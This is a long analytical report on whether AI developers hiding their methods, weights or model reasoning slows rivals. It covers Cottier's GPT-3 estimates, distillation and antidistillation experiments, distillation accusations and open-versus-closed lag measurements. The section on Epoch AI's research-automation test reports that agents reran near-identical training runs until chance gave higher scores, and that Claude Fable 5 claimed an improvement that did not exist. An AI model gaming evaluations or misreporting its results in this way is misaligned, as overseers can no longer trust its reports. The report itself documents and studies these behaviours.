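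Little direct evidence supports the figure. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher at DeepMind, told Cottier that the people who built Gopher had started scaling up language models soon after he arrived in October 2019, and that GPT-3 gave the work an extra push within the organisation. A researcher who had trained large models at an AI safety laboratory guessed that GPT-3 led other laboratories to move in this direction about a year earlier than they otherwise would have. Irving's account suggests that GPT-3 had a modest effect on a project already under way, while the other researcher's guess suggests a large effect. Cottier's interval is wide enough to include both.

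Cottier also couldn't tell whether the laboratories had reacted to the paper, to the publicity in July or to earlier inside knowledge. This matters for withholding because delaying a paper doesn't stop gossip. He suspected that news sometimes leaks between laboratories. A magazine article seems to have described OpenAI's image generator DALL-E, or an early form of it, 11 months before OpenAI announced it.

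Cottier also estimated that if OpenAI had never published its papers on GPT-3 and on scaling, another group would have taken six months, again with an interval of one to 18, to discover one or the other. This is a separate question from how much the news sped up two particular laboratories, so the identical answers suggest that both rest on one rough judgement.

Even so, the estimate makes it possible to work out roughly what OpenAI's four-month delay achieved. DeepMind finished training Gopher in December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper. If the news saved it six months, it would otherwise have needed 13, so the news made the remaining work 13/7 times as fast. With a delay $d$ of four months and a speed-up $s$ of 13/7, the formula for time bought, $d(1-1/s)$, gives

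$$4\left(1-\frac{7}{13}\right)\approx 1.8 \text{ months}$$

Using the ends of Cottier's interval gives a range of about two weeks to just under three months. The calculation assumes that DeepMind heard nothing before May 2020 and that the news sped up all the remaining work evenly. If the news leaked earlier, the true figure would be smaller. Cottier thought the delays to the GPT-3 and Gopher papers had probably slowed the spread of such models significantly, though he didn't estimate by how much, and these numbers fit Cameron's indifference better than Cottier's view.

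DeepMind waited longer than OpenAI had. It published its paper on Gopher in December 2021, a year after training the model. Cottier counted nine of those months as deliberate delay, again allowing three for writing up, and thought DeepMind waited partly to delay wide access to a powerful model. DeepMind had built a better model than GPT-3 within seven months of the GPT-3 paper, but outsiders had no way of knowing this until more than 18 months after that paper. Each month of delay probably held competitors back less than a month of OpenAI's delay had, because they could already see from GPT-3 that the approach worked.

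### Was GPT-3 eleven months early?

A surprising result should change rivals' plans more than one they already expected. Cottier therefore estimated when people would have expected a model like GPT-3 if OpenAI had not published it. He concluded from a weighted average of three estimates that GPT-3 came 11 months early, with a 90% interval of five to 17 months.

| Basis of the estimate | Expected date | Months after May 2020 | Weight |
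|---|---|---|---|
| When a typical notable model would use as much training computation as GPT-3 | June 2022 | 25 | 30% |
| When a model far above the trend would do so | July 2020 | 2 | 50% |
| One researcher's remark | May 2021 | 12 | 20% |

The average is $0.3\times25+0.5\times2+0.2\times12=10.9$ months.

Cottier recognised that the first row sets too low a standard, because GPT-3 was one of the most expensive models of its time and nobody would have expected a typical model to match it. For the second row, he saw on a chart that some past models used about ten times as much computation as the trend predicted, so he read off when the trend would reach a tenth of GPT-3's level. Although he judged this by eye, he considered it the closest of the three estimates to what he wanted to know, and it implies that GPT-3 was hardly early. Without the first row, the weighted average drops from 11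 months to about five.

The third row comes from the researcher who guessed that GPT-3 had pushed other laboratories forward by about a year. Cottier admitted that this didn't directly answer the question of when people expected GPT-3, and gave it the least weight.

The interval is probably too narrow as well. Cottier allowed each estimate an error of about ten months either way. If the three errors are independent, they partly cancel out, and the error of the average is

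$$10\sqrt{0.3^2+0.5^2+0.2^2}\approx 6 \text{ months}$$

which gives the published range of five to 17. But the first two estimates use the same data and the same trend, so they are likely to be wrong in the same direction. If all three errors moved together, the range would be one to 21 months. Cottier noted the problem and said that the interval should be wider.

Even a precise version of this number would not measure how much withholding results delays rivals. It compares GPT-3 with a trend in spending on computation, and a rich company can depart from that trend whenever its managers choose. Cottier thought GPT-3 was early mainly because OpenAI was willing to pay for it and Google, which could have afforded it, was not. Estimating the delay would require knowing when Google's managers would have changed their minds, which can't be read from a chart of past models.

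### What the technical details were worth

Cottier also estimated how much rivals gained from specific things that developers published. One was hyperparameters, the settings engineers choose before training begins, such as how strongly the model adjusts after each batch of examples. Finding good settings requires test runs, so a published list saves money. Cottier estimated that knowing all of GPT-3's settings saved 8% of the computation needed to replicate it (interval: 1% to 20%). For Meta's replication, that is about $440,000 of a total of some $6 million.

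This estimate also combines one expert's opinion with Cottier's intuition. The expert thought the search for settings took about 10% of a project's computation, while Cottier's first guess was 35%. He gave the expert's figure three times the weight of his own, which led to 16%. He then halved the result because a replicator could have borrowed settings from other published models.

Technical details mattered more to weak groups than to strong ones. EleutherAI, a volunteer collective, wanted to replicate GPT-3 but produced only a much smaller model. Cottier thought that published training code would have saved it two months, but Meta only two weeks. He was 90% confident that code published long after a model saves the leading developers no more than a month, since they have their own. In his account, knowing that GPT-3 worked saved Google and DeepMind about half a year, while the technical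 details saved weeks, mostly for groups that were no threat to the leaders. DeepSeek's quick progress after o1 fits this pattern, since it had almost none of OpenAI's reasoning text to learn from.

When a developer withholds a detail, someone else may also publish a substitute. OpenAI did not explain or release the software that let it train GPT-3 across many chips. Researchers at Nvidia and elsewhere wrote and published their own, and Meta and AI21 built on Nvidia's code. Nvidia had a similar reason to publish as Google's cloud business, because such software helps sell its chips.

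Withholding the weights worked much better. Nobody outside OpenAI could download a comparable model until Meta began giving researchers access to OPT-175B in May 2022, about two years after the GPT-3 paper. Cottier later accepted that even OPT-175B was probably much worse than GPT-3. Shevlane and Cottier both attribute the delay to the cost of computation. Cottier estimated that GPT-3 cost about $49 million, including failed attempts and preliminary experiments, with an interval of $15 million to $130 million. That cost kept out almost everyone except OpenAI's closest rivals, which could afford it.

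### From delayed papers to missing details

In all of Cottier's case studies, the developers eventually published the model's design, hyperparameters and training method. OpenAI departed from this practice in March 2023, when its technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size and design, the hardware, the amount of computation, the data and the training method. OpenAI gave both competition and safety as reasons. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told *The Verge* that competition was the more important reason at the time.

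The report did include GPT-4's test scores. It also showed that OpenAI had predicted some of the model's performance from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation. This gave competitors new evidence that scaling still worked predictably. Cottier believed that Google and DeepMind had needed to learn this in 2020, but by 2023 they needed little persuading.

The change also removed the pressure that Cameron had described. In 2020 OpenAI could lose credit for GPT-3 if another group published first, so it could delay the paper only for months. A company that gets its credit and income from a product can withhold the technical details permanently. But customers then show publicly what the product can do, as they did in July 2020.

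Google tightened its rules at about the same time. In February 2023 Jeff Dean, its longtime head of AI, told staff to hold off on sharing their work outside the company, according to a *Washington Post* article quoted in Slashdot's *Google Shared AI Knowledge With the World*. Dean's researchers had published nearly 500 studies since 2019. The article attributes the change to the launch of ChatGPT.

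DeepMind, which merged with Google's other main AI laboratory that spring, went further. According to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), seven current and former scientists told the *Financial Times* in 2025 that DeepMind had introduced stricter vetting to protect its lead. The new rules included the six-month embargo on some papers, and *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) reports that researchers also had to get several approvals before publishing. Six months is shorter than Cottier's estimate of how long DeepMind deliberately delayed Gopher, but unlike that delay, the embargo is a standing rule for a whole class of papers, and its reason is commercial.

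Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian start-up Iris.ai, objected that such rules might have delayed AlphaFold, DeepMind's widely used system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Iris.ai makes software for working with scientific research, so Abildgaard has an interest in open publication. But the objection has merit, because an embargo aimed at a handful of competitors also keeps the result from every scientist who could have used it.

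### Checking the forecast

Cottier predicted, with 70% confidence, that the three leading developers of language models would become more closed on average than they were in 2022. He expected them to want to keep their lead, protect their intellectual property, avoid regulators' attention, and limit misuse and the bad publicity that comes with it. He was 65% confident that Google would openly release fewer of its best models.

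The study's main forecast has held up well. GPT-4's report appeared within months of the study, and Google restricted publication for reasons close to those predicted. In June 2026 The Information reported that Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, was urging academics to publish openly because the frontier companies were sharing less of their research. OpenAI's open-weights models of 2025 are an exception, but they were weaker than its best models.

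A precise score is impossible because Cottier didn't define a measure of closedness. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, which presents a yearly index of what AI companies disclose, gives some independent support. Ten companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, disclosed none of the key information about their models' environmental impact. Energy figures would help a competitor estimate how much computation a model took, but a company might also withhold them to avoid criticism. The ten also include DeepSeek and Alibaba, which both publish weights, so a company can release a model without disclosing how it made it.

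Secrecy may also have spread to safety research, which Cottier's forecast didn't cover. The forum post *On closed-door AI safety research* concludes from several accounts that frontier laboratories keep some of this research internal. According to the post, the reasons are much less certain and may be harmless. If laboratories are withholding useful safety results to stay ahead, their rivals may be building equally powerful systems with weaker safeguards.

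Cottier also predicted that closed laboratories would provoke others into releasing models on purpose. He was 70% confident that, for the next five years, at least one developer willing to do this would stay within a year of the best language models, and he named Meta as a candidate. DeepSeek has fit this description better than Meta, with an open-weights model that matched o1's published scores in 19 weeks.

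Cottier thought it more likely than not that this source of openness would shrink after those five years, which end in late 2027, either because the leaders had pulled too far ahead or because the open developers had decided that releasing such powerful models was too dangerous. He didn't mention pressure from the closed companies. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that by July 2026 both companies were warning policymakers in Washington about powerful open-weights models, and noted that both stand to gain from greater scrutiny of such models.

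## Experiments on what rivals learn from a model's outputs

Cottier had to guess how much GPT-3 sped up Google and DeepMind, because nobody can observe what would have happened without it. Distillation is easier to study because a researcher can train one copy of a small model on a stronger model's outputs, leave another copy unchanged, and give both the same test. Such experiments show roughly what OpenAI kept from competitors by hiding o1's raw chain of thought, at least for small models and problems with checkable answers.

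### How a distillation experiment works

The researcher starts with a set of prompts, such as 10,000 mathematics problems, and sends them to the stronger model, called the teacher. The teacher may return only an answer, an answer with a summary of its reasoning, or an answer with the full reasoning. The researcher records the output and uses it to fine-tune a weaker model, the student. (Fine-tuning means giving a finished model some further training.)

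During fine-tuning, the student reads the teacher's text one token at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

$$L = -\sum_t \log p_S(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is the teacher's token at position $t$, and $p_S$ is the probability the student gave it. A token that the student thought had a 10% chance adds 2.3 to the total, and one it gave a 50% chance adds 0.7. A final answer may be only a few tokens long, so it gives the student little to learn from. The reasoning behind it can run to thousands.

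Finally, the researcher tests the student on new problems and compares it with the same model before fine-tuning. Without this comparison, the results would be misleading because many small models are already good at mathematics.

### Training on full reasoning

DeepSeek compared distillation with reinforcement learning, using the same 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba for both. It fine-tuned one copy on 800,000 samples generated with R1. It put the other through more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and science problems, without a teacher. *DeepSeek-R1* gives these scores:

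| Test | Reinforcement learning alone | Distillation from R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 91.6% | 94.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 55.0% | 62.1% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2% | 57.2% |

The distilled copy did better on every test, by 13 points on average. But the other copy still roughly matched QwQ, which Alibaba had released two months before R1.

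Mistral, a French developer, found a much smaller difference. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) reports that the company's 24-billion-parameter model averaged 60.71 after distillation from a larger Mistral model and 58.91 after reinforcement learning alone. Mistral may have had a weaker teacher or a better method of reinforcement learning for small models. Either way, distillation does not always give the 13-point advantage found in DeepSeek's experiment.

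Examples of a teacher model's reasoning seem to matter less as the student model gets bigger. When DeepSeek tried reinforcement learning on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, their AIME scores did not improve meaningfully, and their longer outputs became repetitive. The 671-billion-parameter R1-Zero, trained without any examples of reasoning, reached 77.9% on AIME, compared with 79.8% for the final R1.

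A small student model doesn't necessarily need much text. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for the simplest way to produce a strong reasoning model. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking still showed its reasoning at the time, so they collected its outputs on about 59,000 questions and chose 1,000 that were difficult, varied and well formatted. Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model on these took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or about seven chip-hours.

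The model solved 8 of the 30 AIME problems before this training and 15 afterwards. It solved 17 (56.7%) when the researchers also made it reason for longer by adding the word "Wait" each time it was about to stop. That beat o1-preview's 44.6% and nearly matched Gemini's 60%. AIME is a small test, but the model also improved from 84.0% to 92.6% on the 500 problems of MATH-500. It remained far behind o1-preview in science, with 59.6% against 73.3%.

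Muennighoff and colleagues found that training on 1,000 selected examples worked much better than training on 1,000 random ones, and almost as well as training on all 59,000. Only 53.6% of the selected solutions were correct, so the student model was probably learning how to work through problems more than it was learning facts. If so, a developer can't protect its model's reasoning just by limiting how much of it each customer can see, because a rival may need only a thousand good examples to learn from it.

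The *s1* paper also showed accuracy rising as the model reasoned for longer, much as OpenAI had shown for o1. Distillation may have had little to do with this, because *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found the same pattern in models not trained by distillation. It attributed the pattern mainly to cutting the model's reasoning off early, which lowers accuracy when the reasoning is short. This finding weakens the claim that *s1* reproduced o1's scaling behaviour, but not the evidence that the student got better at mathematics.

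### Full reasoning, summaries and answers

Neither DeepSeek nor the *s1* team trained a student on the teacher's answers alone, so their experiments don't show how much of the improvement came from the reasoning. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov made this comparison in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (2026). They used R1 as the teacher because its reasoning is public, collected its outputs on 10,000 prompts, and trained students on different parts of those outputs. They also trained a separate model to write plausible reasoning from what a user could see, and fine-tuned students on the reasoning it wrote.

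The table shows the two cases where full reasoning helped most. Qwen is a 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, and Llama is an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta. JEEBench consists of physics, chemistry and mathematics questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam.

| Student's training material | Qwen on JEEBench | Llama on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.3% | 42.1% |
| Answers | 21.6% | 44.0% |
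| Answers and summaries | 24.0% | 45.8% |
| Answers, with reasoning reconstructed from them | 29.7% | 44.8% |
| Answers, with reasoning reconstructed from answers and summaries | 36.3% | 50.2% |
| Answers and R1's full reasoning | 43.7% | 59.6% |

Hiding the reasoning was quite effective against simple copying. Training on answers alone made Qwen worse and barely helped Llama, and adding summaries of the reasoning didn't change much. OpenAI similarly reported in 2026 that student models learned more from exact reasoning than from summaries.

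It was less effective against reconstruction. With summaries available, reconstructed reasoning raised Qwen's score by 8.0 points, compared with 15.4 for the real text, and Llama's by 8.1, compared with 17.5, or about half the gain in each case. Without summaries, the gains were only 1.4 and 2.7 points, which could be chance on tests of about 500 problems. So a rival can approximate hidden reasoning well enough to benefit from it, but in these tests most of the benefit depended on the summaries. OpenAI may therefore have given away more than it intended when it made its summaries fuller in February 2025. However, Zhang and colleagues wrote their own summaries of R1's reasoning, and OpenAI's may be less informative.

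In other cases, training helped little or not at all. R1's full reasoning raised Qwen's MATH-500 score by only one point, from 71.2% to 72.2%, and Llama got worse at programming whichever material it trained on.

Zhang and colleagues also tried GPT-5.4 mini, an OpenAI model whose reasoning really is hidden. Collecting 10,000 answers and summaries cost about $173. Qwen scored 27.6% on JEEBench after training on the answers alone and 43.7% after training on reconstructed reasoning, the same score as after training on R1's public reasoning. R1 and GPT-5.4 mini are about equally good at these questions, so Qwen had nothing extra to gain from the hidden text.

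When the researchers replaced R1 with a much weaker open model, reconstruction did help. Qwen scored 31.6% after training on the reconstructed reasoning, compared with 19.7% after training on the weak model's own reasoning. Hiding reasoning is therefore most useful when no open model is nearly as good. OpenAI was in that position when it launched o1, but only until QwQ came out in November 2024 or, at the latest, until R1 came out in January 2025.

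### Changing the reasoning instead of hiding it

A developer could instead show its model's reasoning but alter it so that students learn badly from it. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, do this while the teacher is writing. A language model normally chooses each token at random, according to the probabilities it has calculated. Their method favours tokens that would harm a student:

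$$p(\text{token}) \propto \exp\left(\frac{\log p_T(\text{token})}{\tau} + \lambda\,\Delta(\text{token})\right)$$

Here $p_T$ is the teacher's usual probability for the token, $\tau$ sets how random the teacher's choices are, $\Delta$ estimates how much worse training on that token would make a student, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight $\Delta$ gets. Suppose the teacher gives two tokens probabilities of 60% and 40%, with $\tau=1$. If $\lambda\Delta$ is 0 for the first token and 1 for the second, the second token's probability rises from 40% to 64%.

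The developer doesn't know which student a rival will use, so it estimates $\Delta$ with a stand-in model. It copies the stand-in and changes the copy's weights slightly in the direction that makes it worse at, say, mathematics. If the worsened copy assigns a token a higher probability than the original stand-in does, a student that learns to write that token will probably get worse too.

Savani and colleagues tested the method with a 7-billion-parameter teacher, a stand-in model from Alibaba and a student model from Meta. The teacher could still get 70% of problems right while writing reasoning that left the student worse than before training. When they instead made the teacher's choices more random, its accuracy had to fall to 20% to do the same damage. Even 70% may be a considerable drop, since DeepSeek measured the same teacher at 92.8% on MATH-500. The testing conditions differed, so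 the gap is only a rough indication of the lost accuracy.

Accuracy also doesn't measure whether the reasoning is readable, and a customer who sees the reasoning presumably wants to read it. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) found that a teacher using this method could reach the right answer but switch languages partway through its reasoning on an English question. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) reports broken grammar, nonsensical tokens and endless repetition. It also criticises DOGe, a related defence that retrains the teacher itself, for reasoning that abruptly changes topic or keeps restating the same point.

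A developer can avoid making the teacher model's answers worse by rewriting its reasoning after it has finished. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) reports that this worked against student models with up to 32 billion parameters.

A more serious problem is that rivals can follow distillation with reinforcement learning. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applied antidistillation sampling at three strengths, then trained the students with reinforcement learning, and found that the defense broke easily. The students had only half a billion parameters, so larger ones might behave differently. But a serious competitor would probably do reinforcement learning anyway, as DeepSeek did with R1. Zhang and colleagues add that a rival can ignore the altered reasoning and use only the answers, although their results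 suggest that it would gain much less that way.

These defences would also do little to help the safety researchers who objected when OpenAI hid o1's reasoning. These researchers want to know how the model reached its answer, and text that the developer has deliberately distorted could mislead them more than no text at all.

### What the accusations add

OpenAI said in January 2025 that DeepSeek may have trained on its models' outputs. In February 2026 it told the US House of Representatives' select committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions in order to collect outputs systematically, according to Just Security, a law and policy website. The same month, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers and gave a volume for each:

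| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | What it was after, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning; grading of answers; politically acceptable replies to sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, and the use of tools and computers |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and the use of tools |

DeepSeek got most of the political attention but accounts for only about 1% of the exchanges. We can't tell from the volume how much it learned. Its 150,000 exchanges are 150 times as many examples as *s1* used, but less than a fifth of the number DeepSeek used to distil R1 into smaller models. In some of them, DeepSeek asked Claude to explain, step by step, the reasoning behind a finished answer. Such explanations would be more useful for training than ordinary conversation.

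Before Anthropic's accusation, DeepSeek had published a partial denial concerning OpenAI's models. *DeepSeek-R1* states that the company trained R1's base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books, and did not intentionally include text generated by OpenAI's models in the final phase of that training. The denial does not cover later fine-tuning or Claude. Fortune (2026) pointed out that what Anthropic alleged is not clearly distinct from standard industry practice.

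Anthropic claimed that these developers' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, but it gave no scores comparing a model with and without that material. It also had a reason to emphasise the problem, because it supports restrictions on selling advanced chips to China and argued that distillation made those restrictions look less effective than they were. Just Security made a more cautious claim that is easier to accept, that China's apparent efficiency gains "did not rest on engineering alone", but it gave no estimate either.

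DeepSeek's own experiments come closest to estimating how much copied reasoning contributed to R1's mathematical ability, and they suggest it contributed little. An intermediate version, fine-tuned on a few thousand examples of long reasoning, scored 59.0% on AIME, well below R1-Zero's 77.9%. The base model could still have learned something from AI-written answers on the web. To check this, DeepSeek ran reinforcement learning on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model that Alibaba had released in August 2024, before o1 existed. The resulting model scored 22.3% on AIME, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own fine-tuned version. DeepSeek reported these results about its own work, but R1's weights and method are public, so other laboratories can test much of the account.

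Distillation may matter more for the skills that Anthropic said the three companies wanted. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that it had done little reinforcement learning on software engineering because each attempt took so long to evaluate, and that it lacked reliable automatic scoring for tasks such as writing. A stronger model's outputs could help with software engineering, and its grades could help with tasks such as writing. The experiments on mathematics don't measure how many months that would save.

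MiniMax was already collecting Claude's outputs when Anthropic launched a new model, and it redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. This shows how quickly a competitor can respond to a release, although MiniMax only had to change which model it used.

### Giving a model the idea

A test by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, comes closer to measuring the value of an idea. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) report that Epoch asked AI agents to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. That method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, had never seen SDPO. Each received 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and a strong existing method to beat, but no internet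 access.

On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, apparently by adapting earlier methods it knew. But its version trained much more slowly, and the figure fell to 15% after Epoch AI accounted for the extra time. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance, although the model reported that it did. Both models had also repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored higher by chance, so the researchers had to remove those gains before comparing results.

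Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, did better but still fell short of SDPO. The SDPO paper was probably in both models' training data, and both showed signs of recalling it. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method, and it searched the code it had been given for the name "SDPO". Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild the method but stopped after several experiments produced poor results.

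The difference between the older and newer models does not isolate the effect of exposure to the idea, because the newer models are also more capable and might have beaten Sol and Fable 5 without any exposure to SDPO. Separating the two effects would require a version of Astra that had never been exposed to the paper, which Epoch AI did not have.

A fairer comparison uses the same model with and without the idea. Epoch AI came close to this comparison when it gave Fable 5 the text of the SDPO paper, but the model still did not match the published result. Even complete written instructions were not enough for this model and this method. A human laboratory might do better, but the result fits Cottier's finding that groups trying to copy GPT-3 needed engineering skill as well as information.

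The paper also contains far more than the information that an improvement is possible. A closer test would tell one group of agents only that somebody had achieved a certain improvement, tell another group nothing, and see whether the informed agents tried harder or longer. Epoch AI could run this test by changing a sentence in the prompt and using models that have not seen SDPO.

Even that would miss most of what worried Anthropic in 2022. In all these experiments, the researchers had already chosen the project and paid for the computing, so the results show how well a model can imitate or rediscover something once somebody has decided to try. Kuaishou had to decide whether to build a video generator, and Moonshot had to decide whether long reasoning was worth the expense. To study such decisions, an experimenter would have to give research teams a limited budget and several possible projects,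 tell some teams that a competitor had succeeded at one project, and see where they moved their money. Volunteers would have no investors to answer to and no business to lose.

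## Measurements: How quickly rivals match a new capability

Researchers have used models' public release dates to estimate how far some AI developers trail others. In the first half of 2026, a second laboratory usually matched the leader's best public model within two or three months, and the best open-weights models trailed the closed ones by roughly four to seven months. These figures don't show how much longer competitors would have taken if the leader had shown them nothing.

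### Open-weights models against closed ones

The most useful series come from the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR used a version of it to assess Anthropic. The index has an arbitrary scale that sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI found that from January to late May 2026, the best open-weights models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. The average gap in score was 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11.

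To calculate the gap in months, Epoch AI takes the best open-weights model available on each day and looks for the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The time since then is that day's gap. For example, Moonshot released the open-weights model Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and Epoch AI later published a score of 151.0 for it. Closed models had first passed that score on 18 November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.1. If we simply compare the scores, Kimi K2.6 was five months behind on the day it came out, and the gap then grew by a day every day until somebody released a better open model.

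The published average is shorter because Epoch AI allows for uncertainty in the scores. It recalculates the index many times from resampled benchmark results, and counts an open model as having caught up if it beats the closed one in at least 5% of the recalculations. If Epoch AI instead required the open model to score higher than the closed one, the average gap would be six months. The 8-point difference supports the longer figure, since it equals about seven months of progress at the recent pace of 14 points a year.

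The lag is also hard to measure because companies release models at intervals, so a follower's score rarely equals any earlier model's. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that one can measure the lag from the next frontier model above the follower, from the next one below, or from a smooth curve fitted to all the frontier models, which scaling01 prefers. Kimi K2.6 was 5.0 months behind Gemini 3 Pro, the next model above it, but 6.4 months behind GPT-5 Pro, the next one below.

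The choice of index can matter even more. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) used the testing company Artificial Analysis's index instead and found that the open-weights model GLM-5.2 had matched GPT-5.4 after 3.4 months. Applying the same rule to Epoch AI's scores gives a lag of 6.9 months, because GLM-5.2 scores well below GPT-5.4 there and doesn't even reach Gemini 3 Pro.

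Estimates for particular skills fall in the same range. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute put the best open models four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page gives a gap of six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October, and about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

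The overall gap has changed little. Epoch AI earlier estimated that it averaged three months and about 7 points from January 2023 to October 2025. Leading developers became more secretive over those years, and if secrecy had greatly slowed the open developers, the gap would probably have grown by more than one month and one point. But the open developers were also improving their own methods, and they might have closed the gap altogether if the leaders had kept publishing.

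Epoch AI gives two reasons why the true gap may be larger. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers work harder at improving scores on the public ones. Closed labs also don't always release their best models. If a leader has a model three months ahead of anything public, a follower four months behind the public frontier is seven months behind the leader.

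### Chinese models against American ones

Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. For each day, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese score and measures how long ago the leading American model was at that level, treating scores within one point as equal.

The longest gap comes from GPT-4, which no Chinese model passed until May 2024. DeepSeek's R1 then passed the first o1 models in just over four months, but the gap didn't keep shrinking. On Epoch AI's later scores, a Chinese model first passed OpenAI's o3 after nine months, GPT-5 after eight, and GPT-5.3 Codex after five, when Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. With so few models, it is hard to call this a trend.

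This gap is longer than the one between open and closed models, even though nearly all the leading Chinese models have open weights. That is partly because Epoch AI used a stricter rule, and probably also because the open models of 2023 and 2024 included Meta's. Llama 3.1, for instance, matched the score of OpenAI's GPT-4o in ten weeks.

A gap between models can also sound much smaller in scores than in months. Caixin Global (2026), citing Stanford's AI Index, reports that the best American and Chinese models were only 2.7% apart. On Epoch AI's scale, seven months of recent progress is about 8 points, or roughly 5% of a score of 150. Months are the better measure of a delay because percentages mean little on a scale with an arbitrary zero.

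### The first laboratory and the second

The gap between the leader and its closest competitor matters most to a company worried about starting a race. Neither series measures this gap, but it is easy to calculate from the release dates and scores that Epoch AI publishes for each model. Seven models set a new record on the index between August 2025 and April 2026, six from OpenAI and one from Google. Another company came within one point of each record in 23 to 103 days, with a median of 56. The median time for another company to beat a record was 96 days.

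These differences are small compared with the uncertainty in the scores. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 in April 2026 and Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June, but the 90% interval for each is about six points wide. The order can also change when Epoch AI updates the index. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 overtook Gemini 3 Pro after 23 days in the 2026 scores, but was two points behind it in the older scores used for the comparison with China.

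The second laboratory to reach a new capability is much closer behind the first than it was in 2023, when OpenAI's competitors needed most of a year to match GPT-4. The large companies now release a major model every two or three months, so a competitor that matches a capability after two months may only be following its normal schedule.

### Five capabilities and their first rivals

The table covers the same question for the five capabilities that OpenAI and Anthropic partly withheld. The developer kept the weights private each time, so the third column lists what else it held back.

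| Capability | Date shown | What else the developer withheld | First comparable rival | Months to match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 28 May 2020 | Training software | AI21's Jurassic-1, 11 August 2021 | 14.5 |
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | Size, design, data and training method | Claude 3 Opus, 4 March 2024 | 11.7 |
| Sora | 15 February 2024 | Public access; some of the method | Kling, 6 June 2024 | 3.7 |
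| o1 | 12 September 2024 | Raw chain of thought; most of the method | DeepSeek R1, 20 January 2025 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | General access; most of the method | GPT-5.5, 23 April 2026 | 0.5 |

Rivals did not take longer to match capabilities when developers withheld more about them. GPT-3 took the longest to match, although OpenAI published its design, settings and training method. OpenAI revealed far less about GPT-4, but a rival took almost three months less to match it. Few organisations could use Mythos Preview, but OpenAI matched it in 16 days.

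The date of the demonstration predicts the time to match much better than the amount withheld does. The times fall with each later case except for a small rise between Sora and o1. Only 5 of the 120 possible orderings of five numbers fall this steadily, so the pattern is probably not chance. But developers also became more secretive over the same years, so the effect of secrecy can't be separated from the effects of everything else that changed. For example, rivals might have matched GPT-4 in six months if OpenAI had published its methods.

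### Why the table can't settle the question

The most serious problem is that rivals had often started work before the demonstration, as OpenAI had with GPT-5.5 and as Shengshu and Google had with video generation. So a short time to match can mean either that the demonstration helped the rival a lot or that the rival didn't need it.

The rivals also had different resources. Few organisations could afford to train a model like GPT-3 in 2020, but by 2026 several companies could train a frontier model. Chinese developers have had less access to advanced chips throughout, so part of their seven-month lag would presumably remain even if American laboratories published everything.

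Several rows depend on what counts as comparable. There are at least four defensible answers for o1:

| Standard for matching o1 | Rival | Months after 12 September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Level with o1-preview in mathematics | DeepSeek R1-Lite-Preview | 2.3 |
| Level with the full o1 in mathematics | DeepSeek R1 | 4.3 |
| Within one point of the full o1 on Epoch AI's index | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.4 |
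| Above the full o1 on Epoch AI's index | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.6 |

The time rivals took to match GPT-4 also depends on what counts as a match. Claude 3 Opus was the first rival to pass it on Epoch AI's index, but Google had announced Gemini Ultra in December 2023 with scores above GPT-4's on most of the tests it reported. Counting that announcement as a match shortens the time from 11.7 months to 8.8. For GPT-3, the South Korean company Naver showed a larger model, HyperCLOVA, after 12 months, but it worked mainly in Korean. Kling is a doubtful match for Sora because reviewers disagreed about which made better videos.

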